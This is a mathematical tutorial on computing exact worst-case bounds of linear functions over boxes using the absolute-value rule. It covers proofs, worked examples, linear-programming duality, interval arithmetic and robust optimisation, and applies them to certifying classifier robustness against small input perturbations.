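# Worst-case bounds of linear functions over boxes: the absolute-value rule and its use in robustness checks

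## Boxes, linear functions and the worst case

A worst-case bound is a limit on how high or low the result of a calculation can go when its inputs are uncertain. For example, if postage is charged by weight, a customer whose kitchen scale rounds to the nearest 100 grams can work out the highest possible bill without knowing the parcel's true weight. Interval arithmetic is the general technique for finding such bounds. It replaces each number with a range and calculates with the ranges. Scientists and engineers mostly use it to track measurement errors and computer rounding errors. From about 2018, researchers also applied it to neural networks to find out whether a small change in the input could change the network's answer. Neural networks consist largely of linear functions, so the first case to understand is a single linear function whose inputs each vary within their own interval.

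### Linear functions and boxes

A linear function multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. For n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with weights w₁, …, wₙ and the constant b,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

or w·x + b for short. Strictly speaking such a function is affine, and mathematicians reserve "linear" for the case b = 0. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, uses the word in the looser sense, as much of the writing on machine learning does. The looseness costs nothing, because the constant moves every value of the function by the same amount.

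A box is a region in which each input varies independently between its own lower and upper limits. With one input it is an interval, with two a rectangle whose sides run parallel to the axes, with three a box in the everyday sense, and with more a hyper-rectangle. Because the inputs vary independently, a box cannot express a link between them. Albarghouthi gives the example of the points (x, x) with x between 0 and 1, which form a diagonal line. The smallest box around that line is the whole unit square, which also contains the point (0, 1), where the two inputs are as far apart as they can be.

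There are two ways to write a box down. One gives the lower limits l and the upper limits u. The other gives the centre c, which is the midpoint of the box, and the radius r, which is the vector of its half-widths, one per input:

c = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u − l) / 2, and in the other direction l = c − r and u = c + r.

An input that does not vary has radius 0. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use these formulas to switch between the two forms, since each suits a different step of their calculation.

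A small example helps to fix the terms. Take f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, let x₁ vary from 0 to 2 and let x₂ vary from 1 to 2. The centre is (1, 1.5), the radius is (1, 0.5), and the value at the centre is −1.5. The box has four corners:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Value of f |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −2 |
| (0, 2) | −5 |
| (2, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | −1 |

The function's smallest and largest values at the corners are −5 and 2. These are also its minimum and maximum over the whole box, because a linear function on a box always reaches its extremes at corners. It is largest where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, since the weight on x₁ is positive and the weight on x₂ is negative.

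### Why small changes to an input matter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It typically computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, every score is a linear function of the input. A standard test case is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1, so an image is a point in 784-dimensional space.

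A classifier seldom receives exactly the input its designer had in mind, because of noise and limited sensor precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when they differ only by amounts that the camera would have discarded. People also alter inputs on purpose. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversary who manipulates the input to a deployed system, such as a malware filter, to evade detection.

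Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It means an input that differs very little from a genuine one and that someone has constructed to make a classifier get it wrong. The usual illustration is a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly, next to a second picture that looks identical to a person but that the network labels as something else. Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

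Three of their MNIST models were plain linear classifiers, and these fared no better. For one of them, tailored changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel were enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused the same classifier to misclassify only 5% of the images.

The gap between tailored and random changes comes from the number of inputs. Suppose that all 784 weights have the same magnitude a, and that each pixel may change by at most ε. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the effects add up to 784aε. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel and the total has a standard deviation of about 16aε. The worst case is then about 48 standard deviations from the mean, so no realistic amount of random sampling will come near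 it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the change in a linear model's output can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They conclude that linearity alone is enough to produce adversarial examples, given enough dimensions, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Networks can also be fragile without flawed training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) analyse image-processing networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, a single step in the direction in which the output changes fastest is enough to flip the classification. For typical inputs with d dimensions, the step's length is on the order of the input's length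 divided by √d. With 784 pixels, √d is 28, so the step is a few per cent of the input's length, up to a constant factor that depends on the architecture. They also note that a random linear classifier needs a change of about this size, so in that sense the networks are roughly as fragile as a linear function.

### The permitted changes as a box

The worst outcome depends on which changes to the input are allowed. The most common choice limits the max norm of the change, which is the largest amount by which any single coordinate moves. The max-norm ball of radius ε (epsilon) around an input x₀ contains every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. This ball is a box with centre x₀ and all half-widths equal to ε. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), compares the shapes that different distance measures produce in two dimensions. The max norm gives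 a square, Euclidean distance a circle, and the sum of the absolute changes a diamond.

Albarghouthi uses ε = 0.1 for an MNIST digit and introduces the condition as a change of brightness, but the box contains much more than that. Making the whole image brighter or darker by the same amount moves it along one diagonal of the box. The box also contains every speckled pattern in which some pixels go up and others go down by up to 0.1. A guarantee for the box therefore covers many images that no change of lighting would produce. Unless one clips the box first, the guarantee may also cover impossible images, with pixels below 0 or above 1.

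Some authors, including Gowal and colleagues, define the ball with "less than ε" where others write "at most ε". The strict inequality excludes the box's boundary, including its corners, so a linear function gets arbitrarily close to its extreme values without reaching them. The bounds are the same under both definitions.

### A failed search and a proof

Li and colleagues treat a classifier's robustness to changes within the box as a minimization problem. They subtract a rival class's score from the correct class's score and look for the smallest value of that difference over all permitted inputs. If the smallest value is positive for every rival, no input in the box can change the answer.

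One way to look for the minimum is to attack the classifier, searching the box for an input that makes the difference negative. Any such input is a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network, an image of an eight and ε = 0.1. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that improves a candidate step by step and moves it back into the box whenever it strays outside. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classifies as a two.

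Other evaluations had the same problem. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined 13 published defences against max-norm adversarial examples. For each defence, they kept the network's inner layers and replaced its last layer with one trained so that an adversarial example was certain to exist within the permitted distance. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the modified network. In 11 of the 13 cases, the attack was too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, so its failure against the original network had been poor evidence of safety. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and stronger attacks broke the remaining two.

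Every input that an attacker tries gives an upper bound on this minimum, while a proof gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, no attack within the box can succeed. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes such a bound as a certificate of robustness, for a given network and input, against all attacks.

Three words recur in this field, and they are easy to mix up.

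- **Sound** describes a check that never passes a box containing a violation. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, explains soundness as the absence of missed violations.
- **Complete** describes a check that passes every box free of violations. The same survey explains this as the absence of false alarms.
- **Certified** describes a result that someone has proved correct for every input in the region, including all those that nobody ever tried.

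The function f from the small example, whose true range is −5 to 2, shows the difference. Suppose f must stay below 2.5, which it does. A method that computes an upper limit of 3 is sound, since f never exceeds 3, but it cannot confirm the requirement and so raises a false alarm. Now suppose f must stay below 1.9, which it does not. A method that computes an upper limit of 1.8 would wrongly accept f, an error that a sound method never makes. False alarms are tolerable because they only waste some effort, but a single missed violation invalidates the guarantee.

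*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) distinguishes complete from incomplete methods by the bounds they compute. Complete methods find the exact minimum and maximum of the network's output over the ball, while incomplete methods find a lower limit that may be too low and an upper limit that may be too high. Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known method can increase very rapidly as the network grows.

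A certificate also guarantees only the property it states. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the problem as whether every input near x₀ receives the *same* label as x₀, while Li and colleagues require the *correct* label. A classifier that mistakes a seven for a one throughout the box meets the first requirement and fails the second. Neither version covers an image just outside the box. Within those limits, a certificate applies to every input in the box, whereas a test-set score measures performance only on the inputs tested.

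### Too many corners

Most classifiers that people want to certify are neural networks, and the ReLU network is the standard case. It alternates affine layers with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Each affine layer computes many linear functions of the same inputs. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores.

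Evaluating every corner, as in the table above, would find the worst case of a single linear function. Each input is at its lower or upper limit at a corner, so a box with n varying inputs has 2ⁿ corners. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners and 30 give more than a billion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if all of them vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners, which is too many for any computer to evaluate.

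Checking every image that a camera can record is even harder. With 8 bits per pixel and ε = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel can take 51 different values, so a mid-grey image has 51⁷⁸⁴ permitted variants, a number with more than 1,300 digits. For a ReLU network, even checking every corner would not guarantee finding the worst case, because the extreme value may lie inside the box. For example, the function 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is a small ReLU network. On the interval from −1 to 1, it equals 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

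The absolute-value rule gives the exact range of a single linear function over a box without checking every corner. If the box has centre c and radius r, then w·x + b ranges from w·c + b − |w|·r to w·c + b + |w|·r, where |w| is the vector of the absolute values of the weights.

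## The absolute-value rule and why it is exact

The absolute-value rule is exact because the function never leaves the stated range and reaches both ends of it. It can reach them because the inputs vary independently, so each can be set to its own worst value at the same time.

### The proof

Take a box with centre c and radius r, and write any point as x = c + d, where d is the displacement from the centre. The point lies in the box exactly when |dᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every input i. Substituting c + d into the function gives

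w·x + b = (w·c + b) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

The part in brackets is the value at the centre, which doesn't depend on d. Each remaining term depends only on its own displacement dᵢ. The problem therefore separates into n one-variable problems, each maximizing wᵢdᵢ with dᵢ between −rᵢ and rᵢ.

Each small problem asks for the highest point of a straight line over an interval, and that point is at one of the ends.

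- If wᵢ is positive, the best choice is dᵢ = rᵢ, and the term equals wᵢrᵢ.
- If wᵢ is negative, the best choice is dᵢ = −rᵢ, and the term equals −wᵢrᵢ, which is not negative.
- If wᵢ is zero, the term is zero for every choice.

In all three cases the largest value is |wᵢ|rᵢ, and choosing dᵢ = rᵢ·sign(wᵢ) attains it. Here sign(wᵢ) is 1 if wᵢ is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

No displacement in the box can push the sum above |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ, because no term can exceed its own maximum. The sum does reach this total, because the box limits each input separately, so all n terms can be at their maximums at once. This may not be possible in other shapes. In a disc, for example, the point farthest to the right is not also the highest.

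The maximum is therefore w·c + b + |w|·r. Reversing every displacement turns each |wᵢ|rᵢ into −|wᵢ|rᵢ and gives the minimum, w·c + b − |w|·r. The function takes every value in between, since it changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the point where it is smallest to the point where it is largest.

The spread is |w|·r. The function reaches its maximum at the corner c + d with dᵢ = rᵢ·sign(wᵢ) and its minimum at the diagonally opposite corner, where dᵢ = −rᵢ·sign(wᵢ). The maximum is the worst case for a cost that must stay below a limit, and the minimum is the worst case for a score difference that must stay positive.

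### A worked example

Let the weights be w = (2, −3, 0.5) and the constant b = 2, and let the three inputs vary over [0, 2], [−1, 1] and [4, 8].

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 6 | |
| Half-width | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Weight × centre | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Absolute weight × half-width | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Corner with the highest value | 2 | −1 | 8 | |
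| Corner with the lowest value | 0 | 1 | 4 | |

The value at the centre is 5 + 2 = 7 and the spread is 6, so the function ranges from 1 to 13. Substituting the two worst corners confirms this:

- f(2, −1, 8) = 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 13
- f(0, 1, 4) = 0 − 3 + 2 + 2 = 1

The other six corners give 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 and 11.

The row of absolute weights times half-widths also shows how much each input contributes to the spread. The input x₂ accounts for half of the spread, although the interval for x₃ is twice as wide. Halving the interval for x₂ around its centre would reduce the spread by 1.5, while doing the same for x₃ would reduce it by only 0.5.

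### Choosing limits by sign

A program that stores a box as lower limits l and upper limits u can use an equivalent form of the rule that needs neither centre nor radius. To find the maximum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. To find the minimum, it swaps the two limits.

To write this as a formula, split the weights into a positive part w⁺, with entries max(wᵢ, 0), and a negative part w⁻, with entries max(−wᵢ, 0). Neither part contains a negative number. In the example, w⁺ = (2, 0, 0.5) and w⁻ = (0, 3, 0). Subtracting the parts gives back the weights, w = w⁺ − w⁻, and adding them gives the absolute weights, |w| = w⁺ + w⁻. The sign-splitting form is then

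maximum = w⁺·u − w⁻·l + b,
minimum = w⁺·l − w⁻·u + b.

To see that it agrees with the absolute-value rule, substitute u = c + r and l = c − r into the maximum and collect the terms:

w⁺·(c + r) − w⁻·(c − r) + b = (w⁺ − w⁻)·c + (w⁺ + w⁻)·r + b = w·c + |w|·r + b.

The minimum works the same way with the sign of r reversed. In the example, the maximum is (4 + 4) − (−3) + 2 = 13 and the minimum is (0 + 2) − 3 + 2 = 1, as before.

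Evaluating the function at l and at u gives its range only if all the weights have the same sign. In the example, f(0, −1, 4) and f(2, 1, 8) both equal 7, even though the function takes other values within the box.

### A certificate from linear programming

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Maximising w·x + b over a box is a very simple linear program whose inequalities are the 2n limits on the inputs. Linear programming theory gives a second proof of the maximum, which combines these limits.

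In the example, three of the six limits are enough. Multiply x₁ ≤ 2 by 2, multiply −x₂ ≤ 1 by 3, and multiply x₃ ≤ 8 by 0.5. None of these multipliers is negative, so the inequalities keep their direction. Adding them up gives

2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ ≤ 4 + 3 + 4 = 11.

Including the constant 2, the function is at most 13 anywhere in the box. The multipliers for the upper limits are the entries of w⁺, and the multiplier for the lower limit of x₂ comes from w⁻.

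The same construction works for every linear function. Choose non-negative multipliers λ for the upper limits and μ for the lower limits, such that λ − μ = w. Then every x in the box satisfies

w·x = λ·x − μ·x ≤ λ·u − μ·l.

Every such pair gives a valid upper bound. The dual problem is to find the pair with the smallest bound, and w⁺ and w⁻ solve it. Any other permitted pair has the form λ = w⁺ + t and μ = w⁻ + t for some non-negative t, which raises the bound by t·(u − l). For example, replacing the multipliers 2 and 0 for the upper and lower limits of x₁ with 3 and 1 gives a bound of 15, which is correct but loose.

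The function equals 13 at the corner (2, −1, 8), so its maximum is at least 13, and the multipliers give an upper bound of 13. Someone who distrusts the program that produced the bound can check both values with a few multiplications, without repeating the program's calculation. They also need to confirm that the corner lies in the box, that no multiplier is negative, and that λ − μ equals w.

The multipliers also measure how much each limit affects the maximum. Raising the upper limit of x₃ from 8 to 9 raises the maximum by 0.5, and lowering the lower limit of x₂ from −1 to −2 raises it by 3. Raising the upper limit of x₂ has no effect because its multiplier is zero.

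### The support function of a box

Geometers know the same formula as the support function of a box. Ghosh and Kumar (1998), in *Support Function Representation of Convex Bodies, Its Application in Geometric Computing*, define the support function of a convex body A as

H(A, v) = the largest value of a·v over all points a in A.

For a box and v = w, this is w·c + |w|·r, the maximum from the absolute-value rule without the constant b.

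When a plane at right angles to w slides in the direction of w, it last touches the box at the worst corner. The support function divided by the length of w is the plane's distance from the origin in that position, with a minus sign if the plane separates the origin from the box. In the example, the plane 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 11 touches the box only at (2, −1, 8), and its distance from the origin is 11/√13.25, or about 3.02.

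This view gives a second proof of the rule. Adding the support functions of two bodies gives the support function of their Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of a point of one body and a point of the other. A box is the Minkowski sum of its centre c and n line segments, where the i-th segment runs along axis i from −rᵢ to rᵢ. The support function of the centre is w·c. For a segment, as Ghosh and Kumar note, it is the larger of the values at the two ends. For the i-th segment these values are −wᵢrᵢ and wᵢrᵢ, and the larger is |wᵢ|rᵢ. Adding the support functions of the centre and the segments gives w·c + |w|·r.

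If all half-widths equal ε, the spread is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, a simple example of a dual norm. The worst displacement is then ε·sign(w). In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), Faghri, Gowal and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with observing this for linear models.

### The cost of one bound

With the sign-splitting form, an upper bound takes n multiplications, about n additions and one sign check per weight. Computing both bounds doubles this. The centre-and-radius form also needs about 2n multiplications for both bounds, n for the value at the centre and n for the spread. A program that has already evaluated the function at the centre needs only the n multiplications for the spread. For an MNIST image, both bounds together take 2 × 784 = 1,568 multiplications, whereas checking all 2^784 corners is infeasible.

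No exact method can be asymptotically faster than the absolute-value rule. Changing a single weight or half-width can change the answer, so any exact method has to read all n weights and all n half-widths.

A simple search can find a highest corner without checking most of the corners. It starts at any corner and moves the first input to its opposite limit. It keeps the move if the value rises and undoes it otherwise, then does the same for each remaining input. One pass of n trials is enough because the effect of moving one input doesn't depend on the values of the others. In a ReLU network it generally does, since one input can determine whether a unit passes on changes in another.

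A general linear-programming solver would also find the correct answer, but it has no advantage here. Such solvers are designed to handle constraints that involve several variables at once, and a box limits each variable separately.

The arithmetic also suits ordinary hardware. To bound many linear functions of the same inputs, we can stack their weights into a matrix A. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest enclosing box as Ax ± |A|r, where x is the centre of the input box. Both products are standard matrix operations. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, built a system of interval calculations on such operations so that it could use the fastest library routines, including those for parallel computers.

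### Zero weights, fixed inputs and infinite limits

An input with weight zero adds nothing to the range, but it lets more than one corner attain the maximum. Suppose the weight on x₃ in the example were 0 instead of 0.5. The maximum would then be 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the function would reach it at every point on the edge from (2, −1, 4) to (2, −1, 8). In general, if k of the inputs that vary have weight zero, the function reaches its maximum at 2ᵏ corners and at every point of the face they span. This matches Ghosh and Kumar's definition of a face as the part of a body that touches the supporting plane.

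Zero weights matter for software that reports the worst corner as well as the bound. If sign(0) is defined as 0, the formula dᵢ = rᵢ·sign(wᵢ) leaves an input with zero weight at the centre of its interval. The resulting point still attains the maximum, although it is not a corner. Two correct programs can therefore report different worst points for the same box, so a test should compare the function's values at those points rather than their coordinates.

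A fixed input, meaning one with radius zero, contributes to the value at the centre but adds nothing to the spread, however large its weight. If all inputs are fixed, the range shrinks to the single value f(c). A fixed input also makes the dual multipliers non-unique, because its upper and lower limits coincide and adding the same amount to both of its multipliers leaves the bound unchanged.

The centre-and-radius form works only for bounded intervals. An interval such as [4, ∞) has no finite midpoint or half-width, and computing its lower limit as midpoint minus half-width gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. According to Kahan's *A More Complete Interval Arithmetic* (1968), the 1966 book by Ramon Moore, a founder of interval arithmetic, discusses only closed, finite intervals.

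The sign-splitting form still works when a variable has an infinite limit. If x₃ in the example may take any value from 4 upwards, the maximum is infinite, because x₃ has a positive weight and no upper limit. The minimum uses only the lower limit of x₃ and is still 1. A function can therefore have a useful bound on one side and none on the other. If x₃ were unbounded in both directions, the function would take every real value.

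The remaining difficulty is an input with weight zero and an infinite limit. Such an input contributes zero at every finite value, so the rule must treat 0 · ∞ as zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number" for this product, which makes the whole sum "not a number" too. A program can avoid this by skipping inputs whose weight is zero.

### Two functions on the same box

The rule gives the exact range of each linear function separately, but two functions that share inputs may not reach their extremes at the same point. Take f from the example and a second function g(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ on the same box. The value of g at the centre is 2 and its spread is 5, so g ranges from −3 to 7. The function f reaches 13 only when x₂ = −1, and at that corner g is 1. Similarly, g reaches 7 only when x₂ = 1, where f is at most 7. The weights on x₂ have opposite signs, so f and g cannot reach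 their maximums together.

Checking each function at its own worst corner still gives an exact answer to some questions, such as whether f stays below 14 and g stays below 8 over the whole box. A single point that breaks either limit is a violation, so the two maxima don't have to occur at the same point.

The difficulty arises when a later calculation combines the results. Adding the separate ranges of f and g gives a range of −2 to 20 for f + g. Adding the functions first gives f + g = 4x₁ + 0.5x₃ + 2, in which x₂ cancels out, and applying the rule to this sum gives the true range, 4 to 14. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and the two are equal exactly when the functions share a worst point. On a box, this means that no varying input has a positive weight in one function and a negative weight in the other.

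Krukowski and colleagues give a more extreme case with the functions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1. Adding the separate ranges gives −5 to 9, but the functions add up to 2 + z, which ranges from 1 to 3.

A general theorem of interval arithmetic covers these examples. In *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, Walster lists the conditions under which Moore proved that a computed interval is the exact range. The expression must be rational, meaning it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It must involve only real numbers and never divide by zero, and each interval variable must occur in it at most once. The expression w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b meets all of these conditions. But f + g, written out without collecting terms, contains x₁ and x₂ twice each, and plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences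 of each variable as if they could have different values. For linear functions, combining the weights first and then applying the rule once always avoids this problem.

The same issue occurs in planning problems with uncertain data. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, describes a small linear program with two uncertain coefficients in separate constraints. Each coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the two always add up to 2. The program has a solution for every such pair. It has no solution if each coefficient is set to its own worst value, 0.5, but this pair cannot occur because it adds up to 1. The permitted pairs form a line segment rather than a box. The paper proves that this kind of gap disappears if the data in each constraint vary independently of the data in the others and all the solutions lie within a bounded region.

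### Where the rule comes from

Several fields arrived at the rule separately. The oldest version is geometric and uses the support function, which Ghosh and Kumar credit Hermann Minkowski with introducing in 1903.

Interval arithmetic came later and had practical aims. *Interval analysis* (2000), a historical survey, mentions a 1951 book as a forerunner and calls a paper by the Japanese scientist Teruo Sunaga probably the most important early one. Sunaga gave the rules for interval calculations, introduced interval vectors, which are boxes, and explained how to bound a function's range from the endpoints alone. Moore's doctoral thesis at Stanford was titled *Interval Arithmetic and Automatic Error Analysis in Digital Computing*, which shows that its purpose was to keep track of computing errors. A bibliography on Netlib, an online collection of mathematical software, dates it to November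 1962. By the time of *Practical Aspects of Interval Computation* (Moore, 1968), the applications included integral equations and systems of differential equations.

Rump's paper gives the centre-and-radius version as rules for single operations. He writes an interval as a pair ⟨a, α⟩ of midpoint and radius. Adding two intervals adds their midpoints and adds their radii. Multiplying ⟨a, α⟩ by ⟨b, β⟩ gives the midpoint ab and the radius |a|β + α|b| + αβ. If the first factor is an exactly known weight, α is zero and the radius reduces to |a|β. Applying these two operations to w·x + b term by term produces the absolute-value rule.

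Rump also shows that when both factors are uncertain, the computed radius can be up to 1.5 times the true one. For example, the product of two numbers between 0 and 2 lies between 0 and 4, but the multiplication rule gives −2 to 4. Multiplying by an exactly known factor causes no overestimation, and neither does addition.

The formula also arose in operations research, where a planner chooses quantities x subject to constraints such as a·x ≤ b with uncertain coefficients a. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, described the permitted plans using sets that contain the uncertain data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of no earlier work than his on constraints that must hold for all possible data. According to their summary of his result, if the planned quantities cannot be negative, the plan must satisfy the constraints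 with every coefficient at its largest possible value.

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, restate Soyster's model for quantities of either sign. If each coefficient lies within âⱼ of its nominal value aⱼ, the plan is safe when

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + â₁|x₁| + … + âₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

This is the absolute-value rule with the uncertain coefficients in place of the inputs and the planned quantities in place of the weights. Using the numbers from the worked example, if the plan is x = (2, −3, 0.5) and the coefficients lie in [0, 2], [−1, 1] and [4, 8], the left-hand side has a maximum of 11. The plan is therefore safe if b is at least 11.

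A given classifier's weights are known numbers, so taking their absolute values is trivial, but the planner's quantities xⱼ are unknowns, and |xⱼ| is not a linear function of xⱼ. Bertsimas and Sim's version of the model replaces |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and adds the constraints −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. The problem remains a linear program, with n more variables and 2n more constraints.

Researchers in this field soon asked whether a guarantee against the worst corner is too strict. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call Soyster's case extremely conservative because it has every coefficient take its worst value at once. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) develops a general theory for problems whose data lie in a given uncertainty set, with particular attention to ellipsoids. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner decide how many coefficients may be at their worst at once. They calculate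 that, with 200 uncertain coefficients in a constraint, protection against about 34 of them keeps the probability of a violation below 1%. With only five uncertain coefficients, the same assurance requires protection against all five. They assume that the coefficients deviate independently and are as likely to rise as to fall. Neither assumption holds for an adversary who alters an image, since he can choose all the changes together and aim them at the worst corner.

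## Describing the perturbations: boxes, other regions and uncertain weights

The absolute-value rule is exact for any box, but the usefulness of a certificate depends on how the box is chosen. A box that is too small leaves out changes that will occur in practice, while one that is too large contains inputs that never occur, and a good classifier may fail the check because of them.

### One epsilon or a radius for each feature

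The simplest choice is a single epsilon for all inputs. This works well for images, because every pixel has the same unit and range. It works badly for a table of customer data with ages in years and incomes in pounds, because an epsilon of 5 permits a large change in age but a negligible one in income.

A separate radius for each feature can reflect what people know about that feature, such as a sensor's error or how much an applicant could misstate an entry. A feature that nobody can alter gets radius 0. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe their boxes by a vector of widths, one for each feature, and their test data include financial tables and medical images. The drawback is that n radii need justification instead of one.

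A compromise is to let every feature vary by the same fraction γ of its own value, so that rᵢ = γ|xᵢ|. This needs only one number and doesn't depend on the units. But a feature whose value is 0 then cannot vary at all, which is wrong for, say, the debt of a customer who doesn't owe anything yet.

### Clipping to the valid range

A pixel with value 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.1 gives the interval [−0.05, 0.15], but no pixel can be negative. Clipping replaces each lower limit below 0 with 0 and each upper limit above 1 with 1. The interval becomes [0, 0.15], with centre 0.075 and half-width 0.075. The clipped region is still a box, so the rule still gives the linear function's exact range over it.

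The centre of the box is now no longer the original input, and this is an easy source of mistakes in a program:

| What the program does | Interval it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't clip | [−0.05, 0.15] | Sound, but includes impossible values |
| Clips, then recomputes centre and half-width | [0, 0.15] | Correct |
| Clips, but keeps 0.05 as the centre | [−0.025, 0.125] | Unsound, because it misses values from 0.125 to 0.15 |

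For the same reason, w·c + b is no longer the score of the original image. A program that reports this score has to calculate it separately.

Clipping narrows the interval most for pixels at the ends of the range. A black pixel has the value 0, so its interval shrinks from [−ε, ε] to [0, ε] and its contribution to the spread halves. The effect is large on MNIST images because they are mostly black background. Clipping doesn't change the interval of a mid-grey pixel unless ε exceeds 0.5.

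Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, define robustness by the smallest change that alters the classification while keeping the input within constraints such as pixel values between 0 and 1. This is reasonable if the classifier only ever receives valid images. If an attacker can send arbitrary numbers directly to the classifier, the unclipped box is the right one.

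### Standardised inputs

Many classifiers work with standardised features, computed by subtracting a mean m from each feature and dividing by a scale s, usually the standard deviation. The limits of the box go through the same calculation, so the centre becomes (c − m)/s. The radius becomes r/s, because subtracting the mean shifts the box without changing its size.

Suppose that m = 0.5 and s = 0.25. The clipped interval [0, 0.15] becomes [−2, −1.4], with centre −1.7 and half-width 0.3. The valid range [0, 1] becomes [−2, 2], so a program that clips standardised values to [0, 1] is wrong. Applying epsilon = 0.1 directly to the standardised values is also wrong, because it permits a change of only 0.025 in the original pixel. The resulting certificates would cover a box four times narrower in every direction than the stated one.

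One way to avoid such errors is to move the standardisation into the linear function. Dividing each weight wᵢ by its scale sᵢ and subtracting the sum of all wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ from the constant gives a function of the raw features with the same values. The box can then stay in the original units.

People sometimes choose one epsilon in standardised units so that each feature may move by the same number of standard deviations. This accounts for features measured in different units, such as years and pounds, but it also makes the guarantee depend on the training data. If new training data doubles a feature's standard deviation, the same epsilon permits twice the change in its original units.

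### Whole numbers and categories

A box around a feature that takes only whole numbers contains impossible inputs, such as a house with 2.5 rooms. For a single linear function, the bounds are still exact if the limits are whole numbers, because the function reaches its extremes at corners, which are then possible inputs. Limits that aren't whole numbers should be rounded inwards, so that [2.3, 4.8] becomes [3, 4]. Similarly, for 8-bit pixels, an epsilon of 0.1 equals 25.5 steps of 1/255 and should be rounded down to 25 steps.

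Categories are harder to describe with a box. A one-hot encoding represents a category by one input for each possible value, with exactly one input equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. With three colours, the possible inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the colour may change freely, the smallest box around these points is the unit cube, whose five other corners are not valid encodings. For example, (0, 0, 0) describes an object with no colour and (1, 1, 1) an object with all three.

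Let the weights on the three colours be 2, −1 and 4. The colour's true contribution ranges from −1 to 4, since it always equals one of the weights. The box gives −1 to 6, because it allows the first and third colours at the same time. The exact limits are as quick to compute as the loose ones, since they are the smallest and largest weights among the permitted categories, added to the limits from the other features. For a neural network, one can instead run the check once for each permitted category, with the encoding fixed.

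### The dual norm

Other limits on the change lead to regions that aren't boxes. A norm measures the size of a change, and the ball of radius ρ around x₀ contains every input whose distance from x₀ in that norm is at most ρ. For a linear function with weights w, the worst case over a ball depends on the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·d over all changes d of size at most 1. If ‖w‖* stands for the dual norm, the function ranges over the ball from

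w·x₀ + b − ρ‖w‖* to w·x₀ + b + ρ‖w‖*.

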